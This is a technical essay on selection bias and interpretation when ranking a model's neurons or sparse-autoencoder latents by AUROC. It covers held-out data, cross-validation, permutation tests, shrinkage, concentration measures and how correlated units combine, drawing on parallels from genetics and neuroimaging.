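*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the winner's bias relative to its own true value from its bias relative to the best candidate's true value. Suppose the chosen neuron has a measured AUROC of 0.90 and a true AUROC of 0.80, and the best neuron in the layer has a true AUROC of 0.84. The two biases are then 0.10 and 0.06, and the difference of 0.04 is what the researcher loses by choosing the wrong neuron. The first bias matters to someone building a monitor on the chosen neuron, and the second to someone asking how well the best single neuron in the layer represents the concept.

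### Scoring every unit on the same examples

The calculations so far treat the units' errors as independent, but researchers normally score all the units on the same passages. If the sample includes unusually easy French passages, every French detector's score rises. A shared error like this makes the reported score less certain but doesn't change how the detectors rank. If two equally good units have errors with correlation ρ, the expected gap between their scores is 2σ√(1 − ρ)/√π. With σ = 0.04 and ρ = 0.75, the gap is 0.023, half what it would be with independent errors.

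Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the size of this effect in a search over classifiers. Their program scored many models on each data set's test examples and reported the best. The textbook bound, σ√(2 ln K), predicted that this would inflate accuracy by 1.30 percentage points. They measured the actual inflation as the difference between the best test score and the test score of the model they would have chosen using a separate validation set. This difference grew from 0.11 points with two candidates to 0.27 with 80, about a fifth of the bound.

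This result doesn't justify dividing the bias in a ranking of neurons by five. Part of the discrepancy comes from definitions, as Zhang and Zhao acknowledge, because the bound measures the excess over an average candidate and they measured it over one that was already well chosen. Their calculation also assumed 40 candidates per search, but the median search reached only 16. Most importantly, their candidates were competent classifiers that tended to get the same examples right. Useless neurons lack this source of agreement, and if their activations are unrelated, their errors are independent even on identical passages. Real neurons in a layer are somewhat correlated, but even if 10,000 of them behaved like 1,000 independent ones, the best useless neuron would still reach 0.69 with 50 examples of each class.

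### How genetics and brain imaging met the problem

Geneticists ran into selection bias when microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, became common. A typical study had fewer than 100 tissue samples, and several reported that two or three genes could separate tumours from normal tissue almost perfectly. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) showed that the researchers had chosen the genes using all the samples, including those they later used to test the classifier.

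One study reanalysed 62 colon samples with 2,000 genes each, using cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on most of the data and tests it on the rest. The error was 6.5% when three genes were chosen beforehand using all the samples. It was about 15% when the genes were chosen again in every round, without looking at the held-out samples. The same change raised the error from zero to about 5% on 72 leukemia samples.

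They also shuffled the colon labels at random, so that no gene had any real connection to them. When they chose genes using all the samples, a classifier using 128 genes still had a cross-validated error close to zero. Repeating the selection inside each round of cross-validation gave an error between 40% and 45%, as expected from a classifier with nothing to learn.

Neuroscientists had a similar problem with voxels, the small volumes into which a brain scan divides the brain. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found that 42% contained at least one analysis that selected data and then tested it in a way that wasn't independent of the selection. They didn't conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because the distortions may often have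 been small or irrelevant to those claims.

Their first demonstration is the most relevant to probing, because its classifier had separate training and test data. They used all the data to pick voxels that responded differently to different conditions, and only then split it. The classifier could tell which of two tasks a person was doing, and which category of object the person saw, with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. When they picked voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the object category stayed at about 75%. The first analysis had therefore given similar accuracy for a real effect and a spurious one.

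In 2009, Vul and colleagues criticized the same practice in studies that reported very high correlations between brain activity and emotion or personality. A commentator in Discover hoped that the two papers together would force the field to confront the error. Some of the criticized researchers replied that they had already corrected for the number of voxels tested in their search of the whole brain, and that the correlations they then reported only described what the search had found.

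That supports the claim that the voxels are related to the trait, but not the size of the correlations. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the difference by simulating a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests. The search found the right region, but it favored voxels whose noise happened to raise activity in A. In 20 of 100 runs, the region appeared significantly more active in A than in B, compared with the five runs expected by chance.

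### Separate data for choosing and reporting

The most direct remedy is to score the chosen units on examples that had no part in choosing them.

1. Divide the labelled examples into selection, fitting and reporting data before computing any scores.
2. Score every unit on the selection data, choose the best ten and fix their order.
3. Use the fitting data to set whatever else the analysis needs, such as a threshold for F1 or the weights of a probe on all ten units.
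4. Score the ten units once on the reporting data and publish those scores.

A useless unit that scored 0.72 on the selection data now has an expected score of 0.5. A researcher who is short of examples can merge the selection and fitting data. The published score remains unbiased, but the threshold will be less accurate because the same luck that raised the unit's selection score also affects the fit. SAE-Audit, an evaluation of sparse autoencoders, selects on one half of its examples and scores on the other.

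The researcher should keep the ten units in their order from the selection data, even though the plot of their new scores may no longer slope steadily downward. Sorting them again by the new scores would bring back some of the bias. Even if all ten units were useless, sorting them again on 50 reporting examples of each class would give a plot that falls from about 0.59 to 0.41.

Reserving half of the examples for reporting makes the choice of units worse. With 100 examples of each class, it raises σ for useless units from 0.041 to 0.058, so noise is more likely to put the wrong unit first. The published scores still have errors, though no longer in a predictable direction. With 50 reporting examples of each class, a unit with a true AUROC of 0.84 can easily score 0.80 or 0.88.

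The protection also weakens with repeated use. If the researcher sees disappointing scores on the reporting data, changes the labels or the way of averaging over tokens, and tries again, the reporting data has become selection data. Hu and Tang studied an extreme case, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score on those questions was inflated by about 14 percentage points for a set of 16 questions and by about 2 for a set of 256.

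### Cross-validating the whole procedure

Nested cross-validation uses every example both to choose units and to score them, but never in the same round. The researcher divides the data into, say, ten folds and sets one aside. On the other nine, the researcher chooses the unit and makes every other choice, using an inner cross-validation to compare the options, and then scores the chosen unit on the fold set aside. The researcher repeats this for each fold and averages the ten scores. This requires about ten times as much scoring as a single split, but that takes little compute once the activations are on disk. Ambroise and McLachlan recommend ten folds over leaving out one sample at a time, which gives more variable estimates.

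Different rounds may choose different units, so the average doesn't belong to any one of them. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that with thousands of genes, the set chosen in one round may share only a few genes with the original set. If three neurons each rank first in some rounds and the average AUROC is 0.86, then 0.86 is the expected score from choosing the best neuron on this much data. It would be wrong to report it as the score of the neuron that ranks first on the full data set.

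Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, draw the same distinction for prompts. They ask how well a method of choosing prompts will do on new questions, rather than how good the winning prompt is. They repeatedly split a pool of questions, score the prompts on one part and evaluate the choice on the other. Their confidence intervals depend on a smooth rule that gives better prompts more weight instead of picking a single winner. In their main experiments, the rule favors better prompts only slightly, giving a prompt that scores 0.95 a weight of 0.60 against 0.40 for one that scores 0.55. With 8,000 neurons, such a rule would produce a score close to that of an average neuron, so the splitting is easier to apply to rankings of units than the intervals are.

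### Shuffled labels

A permutation test estimates how high the best score would be if no unit had a connection to the concept. The researcher shuffles the labels among the examples, scores every unit again, records the highest score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the 1,000 shuffles give a highest score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.013.

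The researcher must search all the units again for the highest score in each shuffle. If the researcher shuffles the labels but keeps scoring the unit that did best on the real ones, its scores will centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058, and a top score of 0.72 will look extraordinary. The correct comparison is with the highest score from each shuffle, which also averages about 0.72 when 10,000 units are independent. The researcher can also record the second to tenth highest scores to plot the whole curve that noise would produce.

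Shuffling labels doesn't change the activations, so the test needs no formula for the correlations among units. It takes a thousand times as much scoring but doesn't require running the model again. If the examples come in groups, such as several passages from each article, the researcher has to shuffle whole groups, or the test will treat related passages as independent evidence.

A significant result shows that at least one unit is related to the labels, but it doesn't correct that unit's score. It also doesn't show that the unit is related to the intended concept. If the French passages in the data are longer than the English ones, shuffling the labels breaks their link with length as well as with French, so a neuron that responds to length will pass the test.

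### False-discovery control

Researchers who want to know how many units are related to the concept, and not only whether the best one is, usually use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They compute a p-value for each of the K units, sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i × q/K, and declare the first i units related to the concept. With q = 0.05, at most 5% of these declarations should be false on average, if the tests are independent. If only one of 10,000 units is declared related, its one-sided p-value must be at most 0.000005, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 with 50 examples of each class.

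In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) used this procedure to search for signs of hazardous proteins inside a protein design model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents and ran the model on 275 pairs of virulent and benign proteins. They scored each latent by its AUROC and displayed the top ten. In the deepest layer they studied, about 340 latents passed the q = 0.05 threshold, and the best had an AUROC of 0.819 in their results (0.84 in the abstract).

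These latents can't all be noise, because with 275 examples of each class, the best of 12,288 latents unrelated to the label should score only about 0.60. But the paper doesn't describe using separate data to report the scores of single latents. False-discovery control limits false claims that a latent is related to the label, but the latent's score remains biased. Requiring units to pass a threshold can increase this bias. For example, a unit with a true AUROC of 0.70, scored on 50 examples of each class, will pass a threshold of 0.76 about one time in eight. When it does, its measured score will average 0.79.

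The bias in the top VFUSE scores is probably small, since each has a standard error of roughly 0.02 with that many examples. Their order is less certain, because the two best latents score 0.819 and 0.813, and two equally good latents could easily differ by that much.

### Shrinking the scores

Instead of setting data aside, a researcher can estimate how much of the variation between units is noise and pull the scores back accordingly. If the units' true scores have a variance of s² and the errors have a variance of e², both normally distributed, the expected true score is

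average score + h × (measured score − average score), where h = s²/(s² + e²).

Suppose the measured AUROCs in a layer average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.070, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.058. Then s² = 0.0049 − 0.0034 = 0.0015 and h is 0.31. A unit with a measured AUROC of 0.80 has an expected true AUROC of only 0.59.

Hu and Tang tested this kind of correction on their rewritten instructions. With 16 questions, the best candidate's measured advantage over its rivals was too large by 5.0 percentage points on average, and shrinkage reduced the error to 0.6 points. They also found that the normal formula overstates the measurements' reliability when some true values are extreme. In their experiments, the extreme values came mostly from very bad rewrites.

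A layer of neurons is likely to have extreme values at the other end, where shrinkage errs in the opposite direction. The same formula would shrink a French neuron's measured AUROC from 0.99 to 0.65, even though noise can't explain a score that high. The method assumes that the best unit comes from the same bell curve as the rest, which is close to assuming that the concept isn't concentrated. A better version would allow for a few exceptional units among many useless ones, but its answer would depend on how many exceptional units the researcher assumes.

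Xu and colleagues avoid this by using the bootstrap. They draw m tasks with replacement from the full set of N, where m is smaller than N, and rank the models again. They then subtract the new winner's score on the full set from its score in the resample, average this difference over thousands of resamples, and multiply by √(m/N) to allow for the smaller samples. They do the same at every rank to get the amount to subtract from the score at that rank. In their tests on half the tasks, this reduced the average error at rank one from 2.38 points to 0.73.

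The correction should work less well for units. The proof assumes a fixed number of models and a growing number of tasks, whereas a ranking of neurons may have 10,000 candidates and only 100 examples. Xu and colleagues also warn that the correction can overcorrect, or fail to remove all of the bias, when true differences are about as large as the noise.

Every correction makes the estimate more variable, so sometimes it is best to make none. The simulations by Berman and colleagues mostly compared two treatments in an experiment. The raw score had the least bias when one treatment was far better, and a form of data splitting did best when the two were similar. By the same logic, a lone neuron scoring 0.99 needs little correction, while ten neurons scoring between 0.78 and 0.90 need much more.

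### An untrained model and repeated selection

Even an unbiased score may not mean that the model learned anything about the concept. French and English passages consist of largely different tokens, and a network with random weights turns different tokens into different activations, so some of its neurons will separate the languages without any training. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model shows how high the scores go for this reason. If the best neuron scores 0.97 in the trained model and 0.93 in the untrained one, the 0.97 is weak evidence that training produced a French neuron.

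This check requires another pass over the data, and ideally several with different random weights. It doesn't remove selection bias, which affects both searches, possibly to different extents, so it is best to compare scores on reporting data.

The other check is whether the same units would be selected again using different examples. In *Evaluation of gene importance in microarray data based upon probability of selection*, Fu and Fu-Liu (2005) judge a gene by how often it is selected when they repeat the selection on different combinations of samples. For a ranking of neurons, the researcher could draw half of the examples 100 times, rank the neurons each time, and count how often each one reaches the top ten. The case for including a neuron in the top ten is stronger if it appears there 98 times than if it appears 15 times.

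But a low count is hard to interpret. If 30 neurons are near copies of one French detector, each will reach the top ten only about a third of the time, even though all 30 detect French very well. High counts can also mislead. The halves overlap, so their rankings agree more often than rankings from independent data sets would, and a neuron that responds to passage length will reach the top ten every time if length differs between the classes.

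### Choices that add to the count

The number of candidates is the number of scores the researcher could have reported, which is often much larger than the number of units in the caption. A researcher who searches 32 layers of 10,000 neurons each and shows only the best layer has 320,000 candidates. With 50 examples of each class, the best useless neuron then scores about 0.77, compared with 0.72 for one layer chosen in advance. Gurnee and colleagues took the best layer for each concept when they compared selection methods. Trying several token positions, or both the mean and the maximum over a passage, also adds candidates.

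Treating low activations as equally good evidence also raises scores. A single useless unit then averages 0.55 on 50 examples of each class, and the best of 10,000 reaches 0.73. Choosing the threshold has a larger effect. When the classes are equal in size, labelling every passage French gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. If the researcher picks a useless neuron's threshold to maximize F1 on the same data, the neuron will always do at least that well, so an F1 of 0.70 may not show that a neuron detects French.

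*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes a milder form of the bias in studies with separate validation data. The researcher chooses several sets of genes using only the training samples, then uses the validation samples to pick the best set and reports its validation score. Using the reporting data to choose k for a k-sparse probe is the same mistake. This inflates the score less than choosing among 10,000 units does, because there may be only five values of k. Zhang and Zhao suggest following the test data through the code and counting how often a number computed from it affects a decision, as every candidate's score did in their own program.

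Using separate data also fails if the two parts contain very similar text. Suppose every passage appears twice in the corpus with small changes, and a random split puts one copy in each half. The reporting data then repeats the selection data, including its errors, so the useless neuron that scored 0.72 will score about 0.72 again. Passages from the same article, or sentences from one template with different names filled in, cause a weaker version of the same problem.

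Yu and Olson measured the effect for probes that read all the activations in a layer. Related proteins have similar sequences, so they grouped the proteins by similarity and kept each group on one side of the split. In the earliest layer they studied, the AUROC was 0.72 with random splits and 0.59 with grouped ones. Similar examples also weaken significance tests, because 50 passages plus a near copy of each provide little more evidence than the 50 alone. For text, the remedy is to remove near-duplicates and then keep everything from the same document, author or template in the same part of the data.

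### What the caption has to state

Maindonald and Burden (2005), in *Selection bias in plots of microarray or other data*, discuss selection bias in plots, where it can be harder to notice than in a table of error rates. A plot of ten scores shows none of the thousands of units that lost. The caption therefore has to give the number of candidates, counting every layer, position and sign that the researcher tried, and the number of examples in each class. It also has to say which examples determined the choice and the order, which ones produced the plotted scores, and how the researcher kept related examples together. For the French neurons, it might read:

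*The ten neurons with the highest AUROC for French, out of 256,000 in 32 layers, with activations averaged over each passage and high values counted as French. We chose and ordered them on 200 passages, half of them French (open circles). The dashed line marks the 95th percentile of the best score in 1,000 searches with shuffled labels. Filled circles show AUROC on 400 passages from other documents, half of them French, with 95% intervals from resampling documents.*

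The dashed line applies only to the open circles. The filled circles come from data that wasn't used to choose the units, so the right comparison for them is 0.5.

Many published captions give less than this. If a caption states the numbers of units and examples, a reader can use the formula for σ to estimate how high the best useless unit would score. If the top bar is barely above that level, the ranking gives little reason to think that any of the ten units represents the concept.

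## Reading the shape of the ten ranked scores

Once the ten scores come from reporting data, selection no longer inflates them, and a reader can consider what to infer about the layer from their shape. In a ranking for French, the AUROC might be 0.97 for the first neuron and about 0.65 for the other nine. It might instead be about 0.85 for all ten, or fall slowly from 0.60 to 0.56. Each shape has several possible explanations, and some explanations fit more than one shape.

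### One leader followed by a drop

A lone high score may come from a unit dedicated to the concept, but a unit can score just as well by responding to something that accompanies the concept in the data. For example, a neuron that responds only to the word "les" would separate French passages from English ones almost perfectly, because most French passages contain the word and hardly any English ones do. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that activate for the names of particular kinds of athlete, then averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most responded to anything connected with the athlete's sport, and the hockey neuron appeared to respond to Canada.

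Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, controls for a giveaway word by keeping it in the negative examples. To find neurons for Python's "for" loop, he compares prompts that contain a loop with prompts where "for" appears in a string, a comment or another grammatical role, surrounded by similar code. A neuron that responds only to the word responds about equally, on average, to both sets. For French, the equivalent negative examples would be English passages that quote French words and titles.

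Even a unit that tracks the concept may not hold most of the layer's information about it. The sentiment neuron predicted sentiment very well on its own, yet a classifier without it did almost as well. The drop from the first score to the second would look the same whether the rest of the layer held a lot of information about sentiment or none.

### A high plateau

Ten similar high scores may come from near copies of one detector or from detectors that differ greatly in quality. AUROC can't exceed 1, so differences between good units shrink as they approach it. Under the normal approximation, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), doubling the squared separation d′² raises an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.64 and one of 0.80 to 0.88, but one of 0.98 only to 0.998. On a plot that runs from 0.5 to 1, points at 0.98 and 0.998 would almost coincide.

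Averaging over passages pushes scores towards this ceiling. Suppose a neuron separates single French tokens from English ones with a d′ of 0.5, which gives an AUROC of 0.64. If the tokens in a passage varied independently, averaging over 100 of them would divide the standard deviation by ten and raise d′ to 5, which gives an AUROC of 0.9998. A neuron with twice the single-token d′ would also score almost exactly 1. Tokens in real passages are correlated, so the gain is smaller. Even so, a researcher who sees ten scores of 0.99 should score single tokens or use harder negatives, such as Spanish and Catalan, before concluding that the units are equally good.

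Labeling mistakes lower the AUROC of even a perfect unit. If 2% of the labels in each class are wrong, every unit that detects the concept perfectly has an AUROC of 0.98 instead of 1.

A high plateau can also consist of units that each track part of the concept, like the neurons for living people, women and soccer players. Such units score higher when each part is rare. Suppose one passage in ten is French, one in ten is legal, and the two are unrelated, so one in a hundred is a French legal text. A neuron for French fires on every French legal text and on 9% of other passages, so its AUROC for "French legal text" is 0.95. A neuron for legal text gets the same score.

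Another possibility is that several properties each predict the label. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens et al., 2025) used only species labels to rank the latents that distinguish pairs of butterflies that mimic each other. For each of three pairs, an expert inspected the five highest-ranked latents and found that three to five of them matched a wing trait biologists already use to tell the pair apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing. The goal was to find such traits, so the ranking succeeded. But it doesn't show how the model represents the species, because a latent for the hindwing fringe can score well without representing the species.

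### A low, slow decline

Ten scores between 0.56 and 0.60 may mean that many units each carry a little information, or that the ten units are useless and happened to score above 0.5 again. The average of the ten scores helps distinguish these cases. With 200 reporting examples of each class, a useless unit's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.029. If the errors are independent, the average of ten useless units has a standard deviation of 0.009, so an average of 0.58 would be far above chance. The errors are seldom independent, so it is safer to resample whole documents and recompute the average each time.

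If the ten scores are better than chance, individual neurons may still cleanly represent narrower versions of the concept. Suppose a layer has no neuron for "athlete" but has ten neurons for athletes in ten different sports, each of which fires on a tenth of the athletes and on nobody else. An athlete outscores a non-athlete when the neuron fires on that athlete and ties otherwise, so each neuron's AUROC is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is close to chance. If the researcher changed the label to "hockey player", the hockey neuron would rank first at 1.00, followed by a drop.

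A low curve can also come from the measurement. The researcher may have read the units at the wrong token or in the wrong layer. Or the units may respond in a way that an order-based score misses, like the dimension that is zero on French and either −1 or +1 on everything else. So a low curve from one layer under one score is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

### Precision and recall

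The sports neurons and the neurons for French and legal text are hard to identify from AUROC but easy to identify from precision and recall. A sports neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 for "athlete". The neuron for French has a recall of 1 for "French legal text", but a precision of only 0.1, because nine out of ten French passages aren't legal.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron of each type in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. When they probed for passive verbs, they found a neuron with high recall and low precision. It fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles in phrases that modify nouns. When they probed for verbs in general, they found a neuron with high precision and low recall. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Both neurons responded to grammatical categories that differed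 from the labelled ones.

A unit can also have high recall but low precision because it responds to unrelated things as well as the concept being probed. The polysemantic compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found all had higher recall than precision. The false positives usually show which explanation is right. For example, prepositions beside passive verbs suggest that the unit represents a broader grammatical concept, while a mix of unrelated phrases suggests that it is polysemantic.

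These numbers depend on the data and the threshold. If the researcher balances the classes, the neuron for French has a precision of 0.92 for "French legal text" instead of 0.1, and looks like a good detector of it. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision gradually, but a sports neuron's recall stays at 0.1 until the threshold falls to the neuron's resting level, when the neuron flags everybody. A full precision–recall curve would show this jump, which a single F1 score would hide.

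### The gap between first and second place

Most measures of concentration come from research on disentangled representations. Researchers in that field try to train models in which each unit corresponds to one property of the data, such as an object's position or color, so they need to measure how far they have succeeded.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, proposed the SAP score (separated attribute predictability). For a property with two classes, they choose a threshold for each unit and compute its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on the two classes. If S₁ and S₂ are the highest and second-highest results, the property's contribution is

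SAP = S₁ − S₂,

which they average over all the properties. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, use mutual information instead and divide by the entropy of the label:

MIG = (I₁ − I₂) / H(Y).

Neither gap has a natural scale. If the top unit has an AUROC of 0.97 and the second has 0.65, the difference is 0.32. If their activations are also normally distributed with equal spread, the SAP score is 0.30 and the mutual information gap is 0.63.

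A small gap is also ambiguous, because the top two units may both be strong or both be weak. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) therefore divides the gap by the top score. AUROCs must first be rescaled so that chance is 0, for example to 2 × AUROC − 1. AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90 then give a relative gap of 0.11, while 0.60 and 0.55 give 0.50, although the raw gap is 0.05 in both cases. The relative gap is unreliable for weak units because a little noise in either score changes it a lot.

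Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that two units that track the same property will produce a low SAP score even if neither tracks anything else. They suggest grouping correlated units and measuring the gap between groups. The correlations should be measured within each class, because any two good detectors are high on positives and low on negatives, which makes them correlated over the whole data set.

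They also take a high score to mean that one unit primarily captures the property. That conclusion is reasonable for the models they studied, which had few units, but it doesn't follow in a layer of 8,000 neurons, because the gap depends only on the top two scores.

### Measures that use the whole list

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, use every unit. They train one model to predict the property from all D units together and read off each unit's share of the importance, pᵢ. Completeness is then

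C = 1 + Σ pᵢ log_D pᵢ,

which is 1 if a single unit has all the importance and 0 if all D units share it equally. A low value doesn't imply that the units are unselective. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found that most latents in the sparse autoencoders they tested responded to only one of their concepts, but that completeness was low because each concept involved many latents.

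The importances depend on the model that produces them. Eastwood and Williams measured the completeness of the same representations with a lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) and with a random forest (an average of many decision trees). For principal component analysis, completeness was 0.32 with the lasso and 0.52 with the forest. Near copies can cause a larger difference, because completeness is 1 if one of ten copies gets all the weight and much lower if all ten share it equally.

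A researcher who has only single-unit scores can apply the same formula to them, or use one of two measures from outside this field. Both need a weight wᵢ for each unit. The squared separation d′² is a good choice because squared separations add when units have independent noise. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, sorts the K weights from smallest to largest and computes

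G = Σ (2i − K − 1) wᵢ / (K Σ wᵢ).

It is 0 if all the weights are equal and (K − 1)/K if one unit has everything. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If m units have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, the participation ratio is m, so we can read it as an effective number of units.

For the ranking with one leader, an AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of 2.66 and a weight of 7.07, and an AUROC of 0.65 to a d′ of 0.54 and a weight of 0.30. The ten weights add up to 9.75 and their squares to 50.8, so the participation ratio is 9.75² / 50.8, or about 1.9. Ten units at 0.85 have equal weights and a participation ratio of 10. A measured AUROC of exactly 1 would convert to an infinite d′, so in that case the researcher should compute d′ from the means and standard deviations instead.

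Wilam measures concentration over all the neurons in the model. He divides each neuron's response to a Python construct by its standard deviation on ordinary code, squares the results, and calculates what share of the total comes from the largest 5%. This share can't distinguish one outstanding neuron from several hundred equal ones, since the top 5% of a layer of 8,000 contains 400 neurons. It also needs a baseline, because the share would be about 28% even if the responses were normally distributed noise. Wilam compares the trained model with an untrained copy that reads the same prompts, and calls a construct concentrated only if the difference is larger than his estimate of the noise.

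### Beyond tenth place

The participation ratio describes only the ten units in the list. A ratio of 1.9 suggests that the concept is concentrated, and a ratio of 10 suggests that it is shared, but either could change if the rest of the layer were included. Eastwood and Williams compared models with ten units each, so a list of ten was complete, but a list of ten from a layer of 8,000 neurons leaves out 7,990. The table shows how the measures change if the omitted neurons all have a true AUROC of 0.50, or all have 0.55, which is still too low for any of them to enter the top ten.

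| Top ten | The other 7,990 | Participation ratio | Completeness | Gini index | Share in top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.97, nine at 0.65 | left out | 1.9 | 0.48 | 0.63 | – |
| | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 100% |
| | 0.55 | 1,170 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 8% |
| Ten at 0.85 | left out | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| | 0.50 | 10 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 100% |
| | 0.55 | 1,390 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 12% |

If the other neurons are useless, the participation ratio from the top ten is right. If they are slightly informative, it is wrong by a factor of more than 100, and the two rankings, which look so different on a plot, come from layers that are about equally spread out. The leader then has less than 3% of the total weight. Nothing in the ten scores can tell a reader which case applies. (Whether 7,990 weak neurons hold 7,990 separate pieces of information, or the same piece many times over, is a further question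 that single-unit scores can't answer.)

Completeness and the Gini index both rise when the researcher adds useless units to the calculation, so their values aren't comparable between a list of ten scores and a whole layer, or between layers of different sizes.

Noise becomes a problem, even on reporting data, if we try to remedy this by computing the participation ratio over all 8,000 neurons. A useless unit has a squared separation of about 1/n₊ + 1/n₋ on average, which is 0.04 with 50 examples of each class. That is much smaller than the leader's 7.07, but 7,990 such units add up to 320. They would raise the participation ratio of the first ranking from 1.9 to about 1,200, almost the same as if they were all informative. With 1,000 examples of each class, it would still be about 13. Subtracting 1/n₊ + 1/n₋ from each weight removes the bias from Σw, but not from Σw².

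Plotting the scores of all the units is therefore more informative, with rank on a logarithmic axis to keep the first ten visible and a second curve computed from shuffled labels. If the units below tenth place lie on the shuffled curve, there is little sign that they carry information about the concept. If they stay above it for thousands of ranks, the top ten are a small fraction of the units that carry such information.

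### Changing the axes

The shape also depends on which axes the researcher uses to read the activations. Suppose one unit has a d′ of 2 (AUROC 0.92), another has a d′ of 0 (AUROC 0.50), and their noise is independent with the same variance. If the researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees, each new coordinate has a d′ of 1.41 and an AUROC of 0.84. The ranked scores change from a single leader to a plateau, and the participation ratio doubles from 1 to 2, but a linear probe on both coordinates has an AUROC of 0.92 before and after the rotation.

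In a large layer, a random rotation can produce ranked scores that start low and decline slowly. Suppose one of 8,000 units has an AUROC of 0.97 and the others contain only noise of equal variance. The rotation spreads the separation over every coordinate, so the best coordinate has an AUROC of about 0.53, and the participation ratio rises from 1 to about 2,700. A linear probe on all 8,000 coordinates could still reach 0.97, given enough examples to fit it.

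Chen and colleagues see this sensitivity as an advantage, because they want models whose units line up with properties of the data, and the gap penalizes models whose units don't. Eastwood and Williams are more cautious. They point out that when the data determine the underlying properties only up to a rotation, completeness depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, but the accuracy of a predictor that uses all the units is still meaningful.

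The problem is most serious in the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary. A researcher can check how much the axes matter by applying several random rotations to the activations and replotting the ranked scores after each one. If the original curve looks like the rotated ones, its shape is no evidence that the concept is spread out in any way that affects how the model works.

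## Telling repeated information from information held in parts

Suppose ten French neurons each have an AUROC of 0.76 on the reporting data, which corresponds to a separation d′ of 1. In one model, a linear probe that reads all ten might reach an AUROC of 0.987. In another model with the same ten scores, it might reach only 0.77, barely better than a single neuron. The probe's AUROC depends on whether the neurons make mistakes on the same passages, which a ranking doesn't show.

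### How the errors of several units combine

Let k units each have class means that differ by d and a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and let any two of them have a correlation of ρ within each class. A positive ρ means that when one unit is unusually high for a French passage, the others tend to be high too. Since the units are interchangeable, the best linear probe weights them equally and in effect reads their sum. The class means of the sum differ by kd. The variance of the sum within a class is k, one for each unit, plus ρ for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the squared difference by the variance gives

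d′² = k²d² / (k + k(k − 1)ρ) = kd² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) when d = 1. For ten units with independent errors, d′² is 10. With ρ = 0.9 it is 10/9.1, or 1.10. If the activations are normally distributed, these values give the AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.77.

| Units read together | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
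| 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

If the correlation ρ is positive, d′² approaches d²/ρ as k grows. At ρ = 0.1 and d = 1, the limit is 10, so no number of such units can do better than ten independent ones.

A code can involve a great many units and still be redundant. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* notes that a single neuron often detects a weak stimulus as well as the entire visual system does, although pooling many noisy neurons should work much better. Correlated noise is one proposed explanation. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports that in mouse visual cortex, information about the direction of a moving stimulus grows more slowly than the number of neurons. It predicts that tens of thousands of neurons, far fewer than the area contains, hold 95% of the information.

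### Units that help only in combination

Real units differ in quality. For two units with separations d₁ and d₂, the best linear probe reaches

d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose unit A has a d′ of 1, and unit B has the same average on both classes, so B's AUROC is 0.5 and the ranking gives no reason to include it. Within each class, B's activation has a correlation of 0.9 with A's. A probe on both units then has d′² = 1/0.19 = 5.26 and an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for A alone. The probe subtracts 0.9 × B from A, which cancels the variation they share, as with the passage-length neuron described earlier.

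Two units of unequal quality can help each other in the same way. With d′ values of 1.5 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, the units have AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.64 separately but 0.96 together. Two units with a d′ of 1 each and the same correlation reach only 0.77 together. Theorists in neuroscience have suggested that differences between neurons can overcome the limit set by correlated noise. *The Effect of Correlated Neuronal Firing and Neuronal Heterogeneity* (Zohar, Shackleton and colleagues, 2013) examines this possibility using recordings from the auditory midbrain of guinea pigs.

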